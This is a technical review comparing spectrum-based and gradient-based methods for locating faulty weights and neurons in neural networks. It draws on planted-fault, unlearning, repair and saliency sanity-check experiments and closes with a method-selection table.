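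Hits are also easier to count for pixels than for weights, because a mask either covers a pixel or doesn't, but a weight counts as hit only relative to some threshold. DeepCover treats a masked copy as failing if its label changed, so it explains correct answers as readily as errors. It identifies the features behind a decision but doesn't identify which weights to adjust.

No known study ranks the same faulty weights by both a spectrum and a gradient. Among the fault-localisation papers, Hashemifar and colleagues come closest, but they compared two kinds of neuron spectrum, one of which first used relevance to select neurons. They discuss Arachne as an alternative but don't test against it. The SpectAcle experiments compared spectra with random choice, and the Arachne experiments did the same for gradients, but they used different networks and faults, so their results don't show which method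 is better. It looks as if the missing experiment would take little work, since someone could compute spectra for Arachne's planted faults or rank the weights in SpectAcle's faulty controllers by forward impact alone.

So far, the evidence about weights comes from indirect checks. Researchers plant something in known weights and try to find it, or they take the top-ranked units and remove them, repair them, or construct inputs that activate them.

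### Planted faults and planted memories

The most careful tests with planted answers use language models. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) planted sentences instead of faults. The sentences were 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether localisation methods could find those neurons.

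Chang and colleagues tested five methods on four models. The simplest, Activations, scores neurons by their activity on a given sentence. Integrated gradients and Zero-Out, which removes one neuron at a time and measures the effect, did better overall. Slimming and Hard Concrete, which come from pruning research and learn a mask over many neurons at once, did best. When Chang and colleagues planted a sentence in 0.1% of the neurons, the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected included more than 80% of the planted ones in three of the four models, compared with about 0.5% for a random selection of the same size.

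This is the closest thing to a comparison of activity and gradients on the same planted weights, and gradients did better. But Activations isn't a spectrum-based method, because it uses only the target sentence and has no equivalent of passing tests.

The planted sentences were probably easier to find than natural ones. Every method did better when fewer neurons held the sentence, and Chang and colleagues suggest this may be because the information was more concentrated. Ordinary training doesn't concentrate information like that. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), a memorised paragraph depends on many triggers spread through the text and on the model's general language abilities. The planted faults in the Arachne and SpectAcle experiments were similarly biased towards influential weights.

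#### LACUNA

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made the planting more like ordinary training. They took 1,200 fictional people from an existing collection, with details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers, and divided them into six groups. Each group got its own random 5% of the eligible weights in models with one and seven billion parameters. Training on text about a group updated only that group's weights, while ordinary text, mixed in throughout, updated all of them.

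The researchers fixed the locations in advance to avoid circular reasoning. Testing one attribution method against another's answer about where a model stores something shows only whether the two agree, and both could be wrong.

Boglioni and colleagues then applied three existing unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget selected information, and checked whether they changed the right weights. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the planted set scores higher for change than a randomly chosen weight outside it. Random scoring would give 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three, SimNPO, reached 0.515. A fourth method, OracleGrad, which is given the true locations, reached 0.915.

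The low scores are not equally informative. MemFlex uses gradients to choose whole modules of the network, and AlphaEdit changes whole matrices in certain layers. The planted weights are scattered at random, so no choice of modules could separate them from their neighbours. SimNPO's score is more informative, because SimNPO trains the model to forget by gradient descent without first narrowing down the location. Its changes spread far beyond the weights that held the information. Still, a direct ranking of single weights by loss gradient might score higher, because common training algorithms rescale each weight's steps, which can hide differences in gradient size. Boglioni and colleagues evaluated the changes that the methods made, not such a ranking.

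Planting faults in a network can therefore show how often a method finds a certain kind of fault, but it can't show that an ordinary error comes from particular weights.

### Removing the top-ranked units

Chang and colleagues also looked for text that models had memorised during their original training, for which nobody knows the right neurons. They switched off the neurons that each method picked for one text, then measured how much of that text the model could still reproduce and how much damage this did to other memorised texts. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after switching off 0.5% of the neurons.

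| Method | GPT2-XL: target text | GPT2-XL: other texts | Pythia-6.9B: target text | Pythia-6.9B: other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The methods rank in nearly the same order as in the planting test, which makes both tests more credible. The best method depends on the purpose, however. In Pythia, Hard Concrete erased the most, but the other texts lost about one point for every four points the target lost. With integrated gradients, they lost one point for every 6.6.

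Zero-Out directly measures the effect of removing one neuron, yet methods that learned to remove many neurons together did better when many were removed. Any ranking of single units may therefore fail to identify the best group to remove. The location was also spread across layers, since switching off neurons in a single layer erased much less of the target than switching off the same number across all layers. The exception was the first layer, where this also damaged the other texts.

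Removal also leaves it unclear whether a ranking is right. When Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that Hard Concrete had selected for one postal address, the model could no longer reproduce other addresses. Hard Concrete may have selected neurons that were too general, or the model may use the same neurons for all addresses. In the second case the ranking is right, and a better one could not have prevented the damage.

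Removing a weight shows that it is faulty only if the removal corrects failing tests and leaves passing ones alone, so the check is a crude form of repair. A change in output is not enough. Datta and colleagues made models collapse by zeroing their top-ranked weights, and nobody would call those weights faulty.

### When a repair succeeds somewhere else

Hase and colleagues argue that a successful repair doesn't confirm a ranking, even though repair is what engineers want the ranking for. Many papers support a claim about location by editing the component in question and observing that the behaviour changes. This doesn't show that the edit had to be there, because the same edit might work just as well elsewhere.

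Hase and colleagues' experiment on editing facts has a weakness. Their main editing method, ROME, achieved more than 96% of the greatest possible improvement on average at every layer they tested except the last. That leaves little variation for causal tracing to predict, and the choice of layer probably explained so much of the variance mainly because edits to the last layer failed. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, where its location should matter most. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, so the ceiling in the first experiment can't explain why tracing added so little.

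They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. The survey *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) offers another explanation, which is that tracing seems to find where the model processes the entity, such as the Space Needle, and not the whole fact about it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) still uses localisation but proposes targeting the layers where the model looks the fact up. It hypothesises that edits there will be most robust, because an edit in a later layer leaves the knowledge in the model's internal signals, where an attacker might extract it by another route.

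#### The right weights against random ones

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) removed the uncertainty about whether localisation had worked by controlling which weights learned the material to be forgotten. They trained two language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on questions and answers about invented authors. They left the material to be forgotten until the end of training, when they updated only a random 10% of the neurons' outgoing weights in the feed-forward layers. They then ran the same unlearning method twice, once on those weights and once on a different random 10%.

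The right weights gave no clear advantage. Across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retaining, none of the 16 differences was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.31). Five runs per comparison could miss a small advantage, but the average differences were also small. Lee and colleagues also trained the feed-forward layers directly to reproduce the outputs those layers gave before the model had learned the material. Training the wrong weights worked about as well as training the right ones.

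Lee and colleagues' experiment weakens some earlier evidence about location. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning only the weights with high gradients was enough to erase memorised passages. A random selection of weights might have been enough as well, so this is weak evidence that the passages were stored in the high-gradient weights. RepTran's repairs of image classifiers also suggest that a successful repair is weak evidence of location, since two methods corrected similar numbers of errors by changing largely different weights. Changing random weights worked badly there, though. Those repairs changed at most 944 of 4.7 million weights, whereas Lee and colleagues changed 10%, and the choice of weights probably matters more when fewer are changed.

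Boglioni and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because OracleGrad, which changed the right weights, did best overall. They also tried to bring the forgotten information back by fine-tuning each model on other personal data. OracleGrad's model then leaked the fewest of the 100 people's email addresses. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO's model resisted as well as OracleGrad's, even though SimNPO had changed mostly the wrong weights.

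The two results can both be true. Changing almost any large set of weights may stop a model from giving an answer, but removing the information permanently may require changing the right ones. Lee and colleagues didn't try to recover the information. But the main comparison in the LACUNA experiments doesn't isolate the effect of location, because OracleGrad uses a different training objective from the methods it beat. Running OracleGrad on a random set of weights of the same size, followed by the same recovery attempt, would show how much of its success comes from targeting the right weights.

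Other work supports the distinction between hiding an answer and removing it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that existing unlearning methods hardly changed the parameters associated with a concept and mostly suppressed it while the model was running. Erasing those parameters removed the knowledge. Hong, Yu and colleagues had located the parameters with an interpretability method, so the circularity that Boglioni and colleagues describe is a concern, but the effect of erasing them is separate evidence that they mattered.

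A repair can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ranking. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and three unlearning algorithms the same. Models consistently lost less of the knowledge they should have kept when the unwanted knowledge shared less structure with the rest. A ranking may therefore be right even if repairing the top-ranked weights breaks many passing tests, because the network may have no repair that avoids this damage.

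### Inputs that excite suspicious neurons

DeepFault checks its ranking by altering images to excite the suspicious neurons and counting the resulting errors, a method Hashemifar and colleagues adopted. Such errors are evidence that the neurons influence the output, but not that their weights are faulty. Unlike removal and repair, which act on the failing tests, this check starts from images that the network classifies correctly and pushes the network into states that may never occur in use.

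The check also fails when a standard ReLU neuron is off for an image. The neuron's output then has zero gradient with respect to every pixel, so gradient ascent can't switch it on, however faulty its weights are. DeepFault's networks used leaky ReLU, which avoids this. Planting a fault could show whether the check helps with localisation. If exciting the faulty neuron caused no more errors than exciting the same neuron in the sound network, the errors would measure only the neuron's influence.

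### Randomising the network or the verdicts

A ranking can also fail a more basic test that needs no known fault. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed its heat maps. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. Plain gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which modify the gradients during backpropagation, looked the same even when every weight was random.

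In a second test, the network was trained on random labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully pass both tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that layer-wise relevance propagation still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, and that input times gradient still showed a handwritten 3. The 3 remained visible because the picture is one of the two factors being multiplied. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out this factor, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT then responded to random weights as they should.

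Passing the test is a minimum requirement, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. In a 2021 reply, reported in *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), Yona and Greenfeld showed that the outcome depends on the distribution of the data, so the test shouldn't be the only basis for comparing methods. The outcome also depends on how similarity is measured. In the original experiments, some measures registered a difference between maps that looked nearly identical. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image classifier and reported two correlations, one of which fell faster when the classification layer was randomised.

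Randomising a network's weights is a poor way to test a ranking of them. A score such as weight times gradient contains the weight as a factor, so the ranking will change whether or not it had anything to do with failures. It would be more useful to keep the network and its activity unchanged, shuffle the passes and failures among the tests, and recalculate the scores. If the ranking barely changes, it reflects how active the neurons are and has little to do with the failures.

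In the ten-test example, neuron B is active in every test, so its Ochiai score is 0.63 whichever four tests count as failures, and the score contains no information about the failures. Neuron A is active in four tests. It scores 0.75, compared with an average of 0.40 over all possible shuffles of the pass/fail labels, so its score contains some information about the failures. But A scores at least 0.75 in 25 of the 210 possible shuffles (12%), so with only ten tests its score could be a coincidence.

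## Which situations favour which family

No experiment has tested both families on the same faulty weights, so the choice between them depends mostly on the kind of verdict available, the number of failing and passing tests, and the amount of memory.

### A verdict on a whole run

Spectrum-based methods have their clearest advantage when each long run only passes or fails, because there is then no loss to differentiate. The safety specifications that Lyu and colleagues use also give each run a number. If the distance to the car ahead has to stay at 10 or more, a run whose smallest distance is 7 gets −3, and a run whose smallest distance is 12 gets 2. But computing the gradient of this number with respect to a weight requires differentiating through the simulated car's motion at every time step, and many simulators don't provide derivatives. With a simulator that does, spectrum-based methods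 would lose much of their advantage.

An engineer could also estimate the gradient by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the tests. For a controller with 675 weights and 100 tests, this takes 67,500 extra runs, while a spectrum needs only the original 100. The evidence for spectra here is moderate, because the SpectAcle experiments didn't separate the benefit of the counts from that of forward impact.

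Spectrum-based localisation can work without access to the network. Kanwal and colleagues divided a robot's workspace into small cubes and counted a cube as hit if the end of the robot's arm passed through it. They used 96,000 simulated runs in which four models tried to pick up objects by turning camera images and instructions into movements. On new runs, the best of 34 formulas scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 70% of the time, compared with 66% for the best measure of unstable motion and 50% for chance. The scores became less reliable when the task changed from picking up an object to moving it near another. They also locate failures in the workspace but don't show which weights to change.

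### Labels and a loss

When each test has a label, gradient and attribution methods are the better starting point, because they measure effects and not only activity. Results from planted faults in Arachne and planted sentences in language models support this.

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked rows of weights in five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, then set the lowest-ranked rows to zero. A row holds all the weights that produce one output of a layer. A good ranking should put the rows that the model can do without at the bottom. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is 1 for a model that predicts every word with certainty and rises as its predictions get worse. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of the rows set to zero. The middle column shows how closely a ranking from eight text samples matched one from 128.

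| Ranking | Rank correlation | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Weight size times signal size | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Relevance and integrated gradients combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The two rankings that ignore the rest of the network changed the least when the tests changed, but they performed by far the worst. Stability alone is therefore not a good reason to trust a ranking.

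This is strong evidence that activity is a poor guide to importance, but weaker evidence against spectrum-based localisation, because average activity does not compare failing tests with passing ones and the experiment's goal was to find important rows, not faulty ones.

### One failing input

With a single failing test, $F=1$, and any neuron or weight with a hit in that test has $ef=1$. The Ochiai formula then becomes

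$$\frac{ef}{\sqrt{F\,(ef+ep)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+ep}} .$$

When only one test fails, neurons without a hit in that test score zero, and the passing tests alone determine the order of the rest. Under Ochiai, a neuron with no hits in passing tests scores 1, one with three scores 0.5, and one with 99 scores 0.1. Scores under the other formulas also fall as $ep$, the number of passing tests that hit the neuron, rises. Jaccard becomes $1/(1+ep)$, for instance, and Tarantula becomes $P/(P+ep)$, where $P$ is the number of passing tests. All the formulas therefore produce the same ranking.

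This ranking favours neurons that are rarely active. If the misclassified picture contains an umbrella and none of the correctly classified pictures does, neurons that respond only to umbrellas tie for first place, whether or not they affected the output.

Ties are also common. With 100 passing tests, the scores can take at most 102 different values. The clothing network from the Arachne experiments has 79,400 weights, so on average nearly 780 weights would share each score. Ties are a problem even in ordinary software, because many lines run in the same tests. *SemLoc* (2026) reports that in 22.9% of 809 real bugs, the faulty line had the same score as at least half of the lines that the tests ran. Ochiai failed to rank the faulty line first for 97.8% of those bugs.

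A gradient or attribution score has no such limit, because one input is enough to give every weight its own value. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to repair models that write code. Its method, ASTRA, deals with failures caused by changes to a software library since the model was trained. For example, a function may no longer accept a parameter that the model still passes to it. ASTRA gets one description of the change and one correct program, and compares the model's predictions with that program token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). A token fails unless the model's score for it exceeds that of the strongest alternative by a set margin.

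ASTRA then ranks neurons by how much each directly raises or lowers the correct token's score relative to the alternative, which needs only a forward pass. Gu and colleagues compared this ranking with two scores that use gradients, keeping the number of neurons and the repair procedure the same. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all their tests after repair.

| Model and language | Activity × loss gradient | Activity × gradient of the score difference | Direct effect only |
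|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 29.8 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 64.0 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 25.0 | 27.9 | 61.1 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 78.8 | 78.0 | 89.0 |
| OxCoder-9B, Python | 40.4 | 42.3 | 46.2 |
| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 82.6 | 85.6 | 80.5 |

The direct score was significantly better than both alternatives in three of the six cases and never significantly worse. However, the repair procedure favours the direct score because the procedure calculates its changes from the same direct effects and ignores what happens in later layers. Gradients might do better with a different repair procedure. On the full set of tasks, ASTRA raised the pass rate from 20.1% to 66.7%, compared with 48.4% for *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025), which selects neurons by activity times gradient.

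These results show that attribution can work from one failing example, but a failing program provides more evidence than a misclassified image, which has only one wrong label. ASTRA presents the task in four different wordings, which gave an average of 85 to 293 failing tokens per program.

### Many failures, of one kind or several

Spectrum-based localisation becomes more useful as the number of failing tests grows. A neuron that is active at random in half of all tests has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being active in all of ten failing tests, so about ten out of 10,000 such neurons would match by coincidence. With 20 failing tests, the expected number is only 0.01. Localising weights takes more failing tests because there are more weights than neurons. Among the 4.7 million weights that RepTran considers, about 4,600 would match ten failures by coincidence, and four or five would match 20. In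 practice, failures of one kind tend to activate the same neurons, so each new failure adds less information than this calculation assumes.

Gradients benefit from repeated failures too, because the peculiarities of single inputs average out. Arachne was most successful with a single kind of error. *RESCUE* (2026) applies a similar idea to recurring failures in language models. With the weights frozen, it uses corrected answers from a teacher model to learn which small set of components is associated with the failures. Training only those components then corrected errors while largely preserving other abilities. These results don't show which family does better when there are many similar failures, so the choice should depend on the oracle and the computation required.

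Both families have trouble with mixed failures, because pooling can hide causes and signed gradients can cancel. It is better to sort the failures first, by wrong label or by similarity of saliency scores, and then rank the weights for each group. The evidence for this is mostly worked examples, along with Levin and colleagues' finding that similar saliency scores often indicate related errors.

A single test can also mix correct and incorrect behaviour. *Denoising Fault Localization with Test Line Proximity* (2026) points out that if a software test makes several checks and only one fails, code that worked correctly for the others is also recorded as having run in a failing test. The paper gives more weight to code that ran shortly before the failure, much as SpectAcle's Hamming window does for control decisions. A generated answer with nine true sentences and one false one poses the same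 problem. Scoring each token separately, as ASTRA does, avoids the problem but requires a correct answer for comparison.

### Few passing tests

Spectrum-based methods need passing tests to rule out neurons that are always active. Without any, $ep$ is zero for every neuron and the Ochiai score becomes $\sqrt{ef/F}$. In the ten-test example, neuron A would then score 0.87 and the always-active neuron B would score 1. Adding two passing tests in which A is inactive would lower B's score to 0.82 and put A first. A few passing tests can identify neurons that are always active, but separating the others takes more of them. Lyu and colleagues limited the pass rates of their faulty controllers partly so that every controller had both passing and failing tests.

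When only failing tests are available, gradient-based localisation is the better choice, because a loss gradient can be calculated from those tests alone. This follows from the formulas, and no experiment has tested it. A gradient calculated this way can't show which correct answers a change would break.

If a network fails almost everything, the fault may lie in how its training was set up, and neither family is the right tool. Kim and colleagues tested existing tools for finding such faults, and the best identified 31% of them on average. This rose to 61% when they also accepted alternative fixes that worked at least as well. GPT-4, given the faulty program, identified 91%. Tests that use planted faulty weights may have a similar problem, since a localisation method gets no credit for finding a different weight that would repair the network equally well.

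### Protecting correct behaviour

When a repair must preserve correct answers, the best choice is a gradient or attribution score combined with passing tests, as in Arachne and NeuRecoverLite. ASTRA instead reduces the change to each neuron in proportion to its mean squared activity on unrelated prompts.

In the ten-test example, A outputs 1 in one of the six passing tests, so its average squared output over those six tests is 1/6. B always outputs 2, so its average is 4. ASTRA's rule changes a neuron's outgoing weights in proportion to its activity on the failing test divided by this average. That gives $1\div\frac16=6$ for A and $2\div4=0.5$ for B, so A's weight would change 12 times as much, whereas the plain gradient ranked B higher. Dividing by activity on other inputs works much like a spectrum formula's penalty for passing hits.

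Gu and colleagues calculated these averages from only 32 prompts. Side effects on unrelated code were small in the two larger models and greater in the smallest, where the repair changed a larger share of neurons (0.76–0.95%, compared with 0.22–0.52% in the larger models). Together with the Arachne experiments, this is moderate evidence that such protection helps. But the protection extends only to the kinds of behaviour that the passing tests or prompts cover, as the sycophancy experiment showed.

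### Whole neurons or single weights

Either family can rank neurons. For single weights, gradients have the advantage, because activity alone can't separate weights that leave the same neuron.

Ranking whole neurons can hide a bad weight even when the score is a gradient. On one input, a neuron's activity times its gradient equals the sum of weight times gradient over its outgoing weights:

$$o_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}=\sum_j w_{ij}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} .$$

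If a neuron has one outgoing weight that scores 0.6 and another that scores −0.6, the neuron scores zero, although removing the first weight should lower the loss by 0.6 and removing the second should raise it by 0.6. In large language models, however, groups of weights are usually more practical to score, because most single weights have effects too small to measure reliably.

### Time and memory

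Gradients take less computation to sum over many tests. For each layer, the software can multiply a table of neuron outputs by a table of error signals to get the summed gradient for a whole batch, without building a separate gradient for each test.

Hit counts can't be calculated from summed contributions. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and one weight contributes 1.1 and 0.1 on two tests while another contributes 0.6 on both. The totals are equal, but the first weight has one hit and the second has two. Spectrum-based methods therefore have to identify the hits in each inference before counting them. With a top-*k* rule, they also have to rank every layer's weights for each inference. Gradient methods lose some of their advantage if they take absolute values or squares for each test before averaging, because they then need a separate gradient for each test.

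Memory matters more for large models. Each weight's spectrum needs two stored counters, $ef$ and $ep$, because $nf$ and $np$ can be calculated from these and the total numbers of failing and passing tests. For 7 billion weights, two 4-byte counters per weight take 56 GB. A gradient stored in 2 bytes per weight takes 14 GB, as much as the weights themselves if they use the same format.

This comparison depends partly on the number format. One-byte counters can record up to 255 hits and would also take only 14 GB in total. Adding up gradients from many batches may require 4 bytes per weight, or 28 GB, to avoid losing small values to rounding. Backpropagation also needs memory for the neuron outputs of the current batch. Attribution is still feasible, as Eswar and colleagues calculated their scores in less than 15 minutes per model on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

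Restricting the search reduces these costs for both families:

- **Neurons:** *LLM Hallucination Detection* (2025) lists 28 layers for Qwen2.5-7B, each with 3,584 outputs. Counters for these 100,352 outputs take about 0.8 MB. The neurons inside the layers are several times as numerous, but their counters would still take only a few megabytes.
- **Layers:** Counters for the 4.7 million weights in the part of the network that RepTran repairs take 38 MB.
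- **Filters:** ResNet-50 has roughly 25,000 filters, so their counters take about 0.2 MB.

An engineer can narrow the search in stages. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach* first switches off one layer at a time to see how much the loss changes, then looks for neurons. *BitFlipScope* (2025), which finds weights corrupted by hardware errors, compares a damaged language model with a clean copy. It finds the block of layers where their internal signals start to diverge, then the layer, and finally the weights. Comparing every weight with the clean copy would find the same errors, so *BitFlipScope* illustrates a staged search but does not show that one works without a clean copy.

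Narrowing the search can also exclude the faulty weight. ASTRA's direct score selects mostly late layers, so it could miss a weight in an early layer that causes an error through later layers.

### Spectra in large language models

No known study from 2025 or 2026 computes a spectrum for the weights or neurons of a large language model. The nearest direct application, the bachelor's thesis *Spectrum-based Fault Localization for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, 2026), ranks whole agent roles, and the ranking is meant to identify the role responsible for a failure. The thesis studied HyperAgent, a system in which several language-model agents with different roles work together on software problems. The spectra record how often each role sends messages and how much the meanings of the outputs overlap. Because the study covers only five tasks, it can show that the approach is possible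 but not how well it works in general.

Two studies of hallucination, in which a model states something false or unsupported, use methods closer to neuron spectra. *H-Neurons* (2025) compares neuron activity during faithful and hallucinated answers, then trains a simple classifier to predict hallucination from as few neurons as possible. The faithful and hallucinated answers correspond to passing and failing tests, but unlike neuron spectra, the method uses the size of the activity and considers many neurons together.

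*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) scores neurons one at a time on medical questions. The score is based on the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a neuron is more active for a randomly chosen hallucinated answer than for a randomly chosen correct one. If a neuron could only be on or off, this area would be

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{ef}{F}-\frac{ep}{P}\right).$$

In the ten-test example, A would get 0.79 and B would get 0.5, the same as chance. Unlike Ochiai, then, this score doesn't overrate neurons that are always active. A score near zero is also informative, because it identifies a neuron that is less active when the answer is wrong. But a neuron that predicts hallucination need not cause it, and the paper concludes that such neurons are readable but not controllable.

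The failing test takes different forms in text. In the hallucination studies, it is a whole answer. *LLM Hallucination Detection* counts an answer as hallucinated if its similarity in meaning to a reference answer is no greater than a threshold. Moving the threshold changes which tests fail, and so changes every spectrum built on them. Code has a more reliable oracle because the program can be run, but each run gives only one verdict for hundreds of tokens, much like the verdict on a controller's run. ASTRA therefore uses failing tokens to choose neurons and runs the program only to judge the repair.

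SpectAcle's weight spectra cover at most 675 weights, while Eswar and colleagues applied attribution to a model with 12 billion parameters, about 18 million times as many. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) tries a third approach, in which one language model proposes programs that repair another. These programs located the planted faults in all 15 cases, in models with up to half a billion parameters. However, the faults were drastic, such as multiplying the weights in two layers by about 2.5 and 3.2, so the result is weak evidence of how well the approach would find the causes of ordinary errors.

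### Choosing a method

| Situation | Preferred method | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on a long run | Spectrum using forward impact | No loss to differentiate | Moderate, but only for small controllers |
| Labels and a differentiable loss | Gradient or attribution | Measures effect as well as activity | Strong for importance, moderate for faults |
| One failing input | Attribution | A spectrum ranks only by rarity in passing tests | Follows from the formulas; repairs of code models support it |
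| Many failures of one kind | Either | Counts and averages both become more reliable | No direct comparison |
| Mixed failures | Either, after sorting by kind | Pooling hides causes and gradients can cancel | Weak; mostly worked examples |
| Few passing tests | Loss gradient | A spectrum can't rule out always-active neurons | Follows from the formulas; untested |
| Correct behaviour needs protection | Gradient or attribution combined with passing tests | Avoids weights that other inputs rely on | Moderate |
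| Whole neurons | Either; attribution in language models | One output per inference makes hits easy to define | Moderate |
| Single weights | Gradient, or spectrum using forward impact | Activity can't separate weights from the same neuron | Moderate |
| Limited memory | Either, for neurons or selected layers | Far fewer scores to store | Simple arithmetic, but the search may miss the fault |
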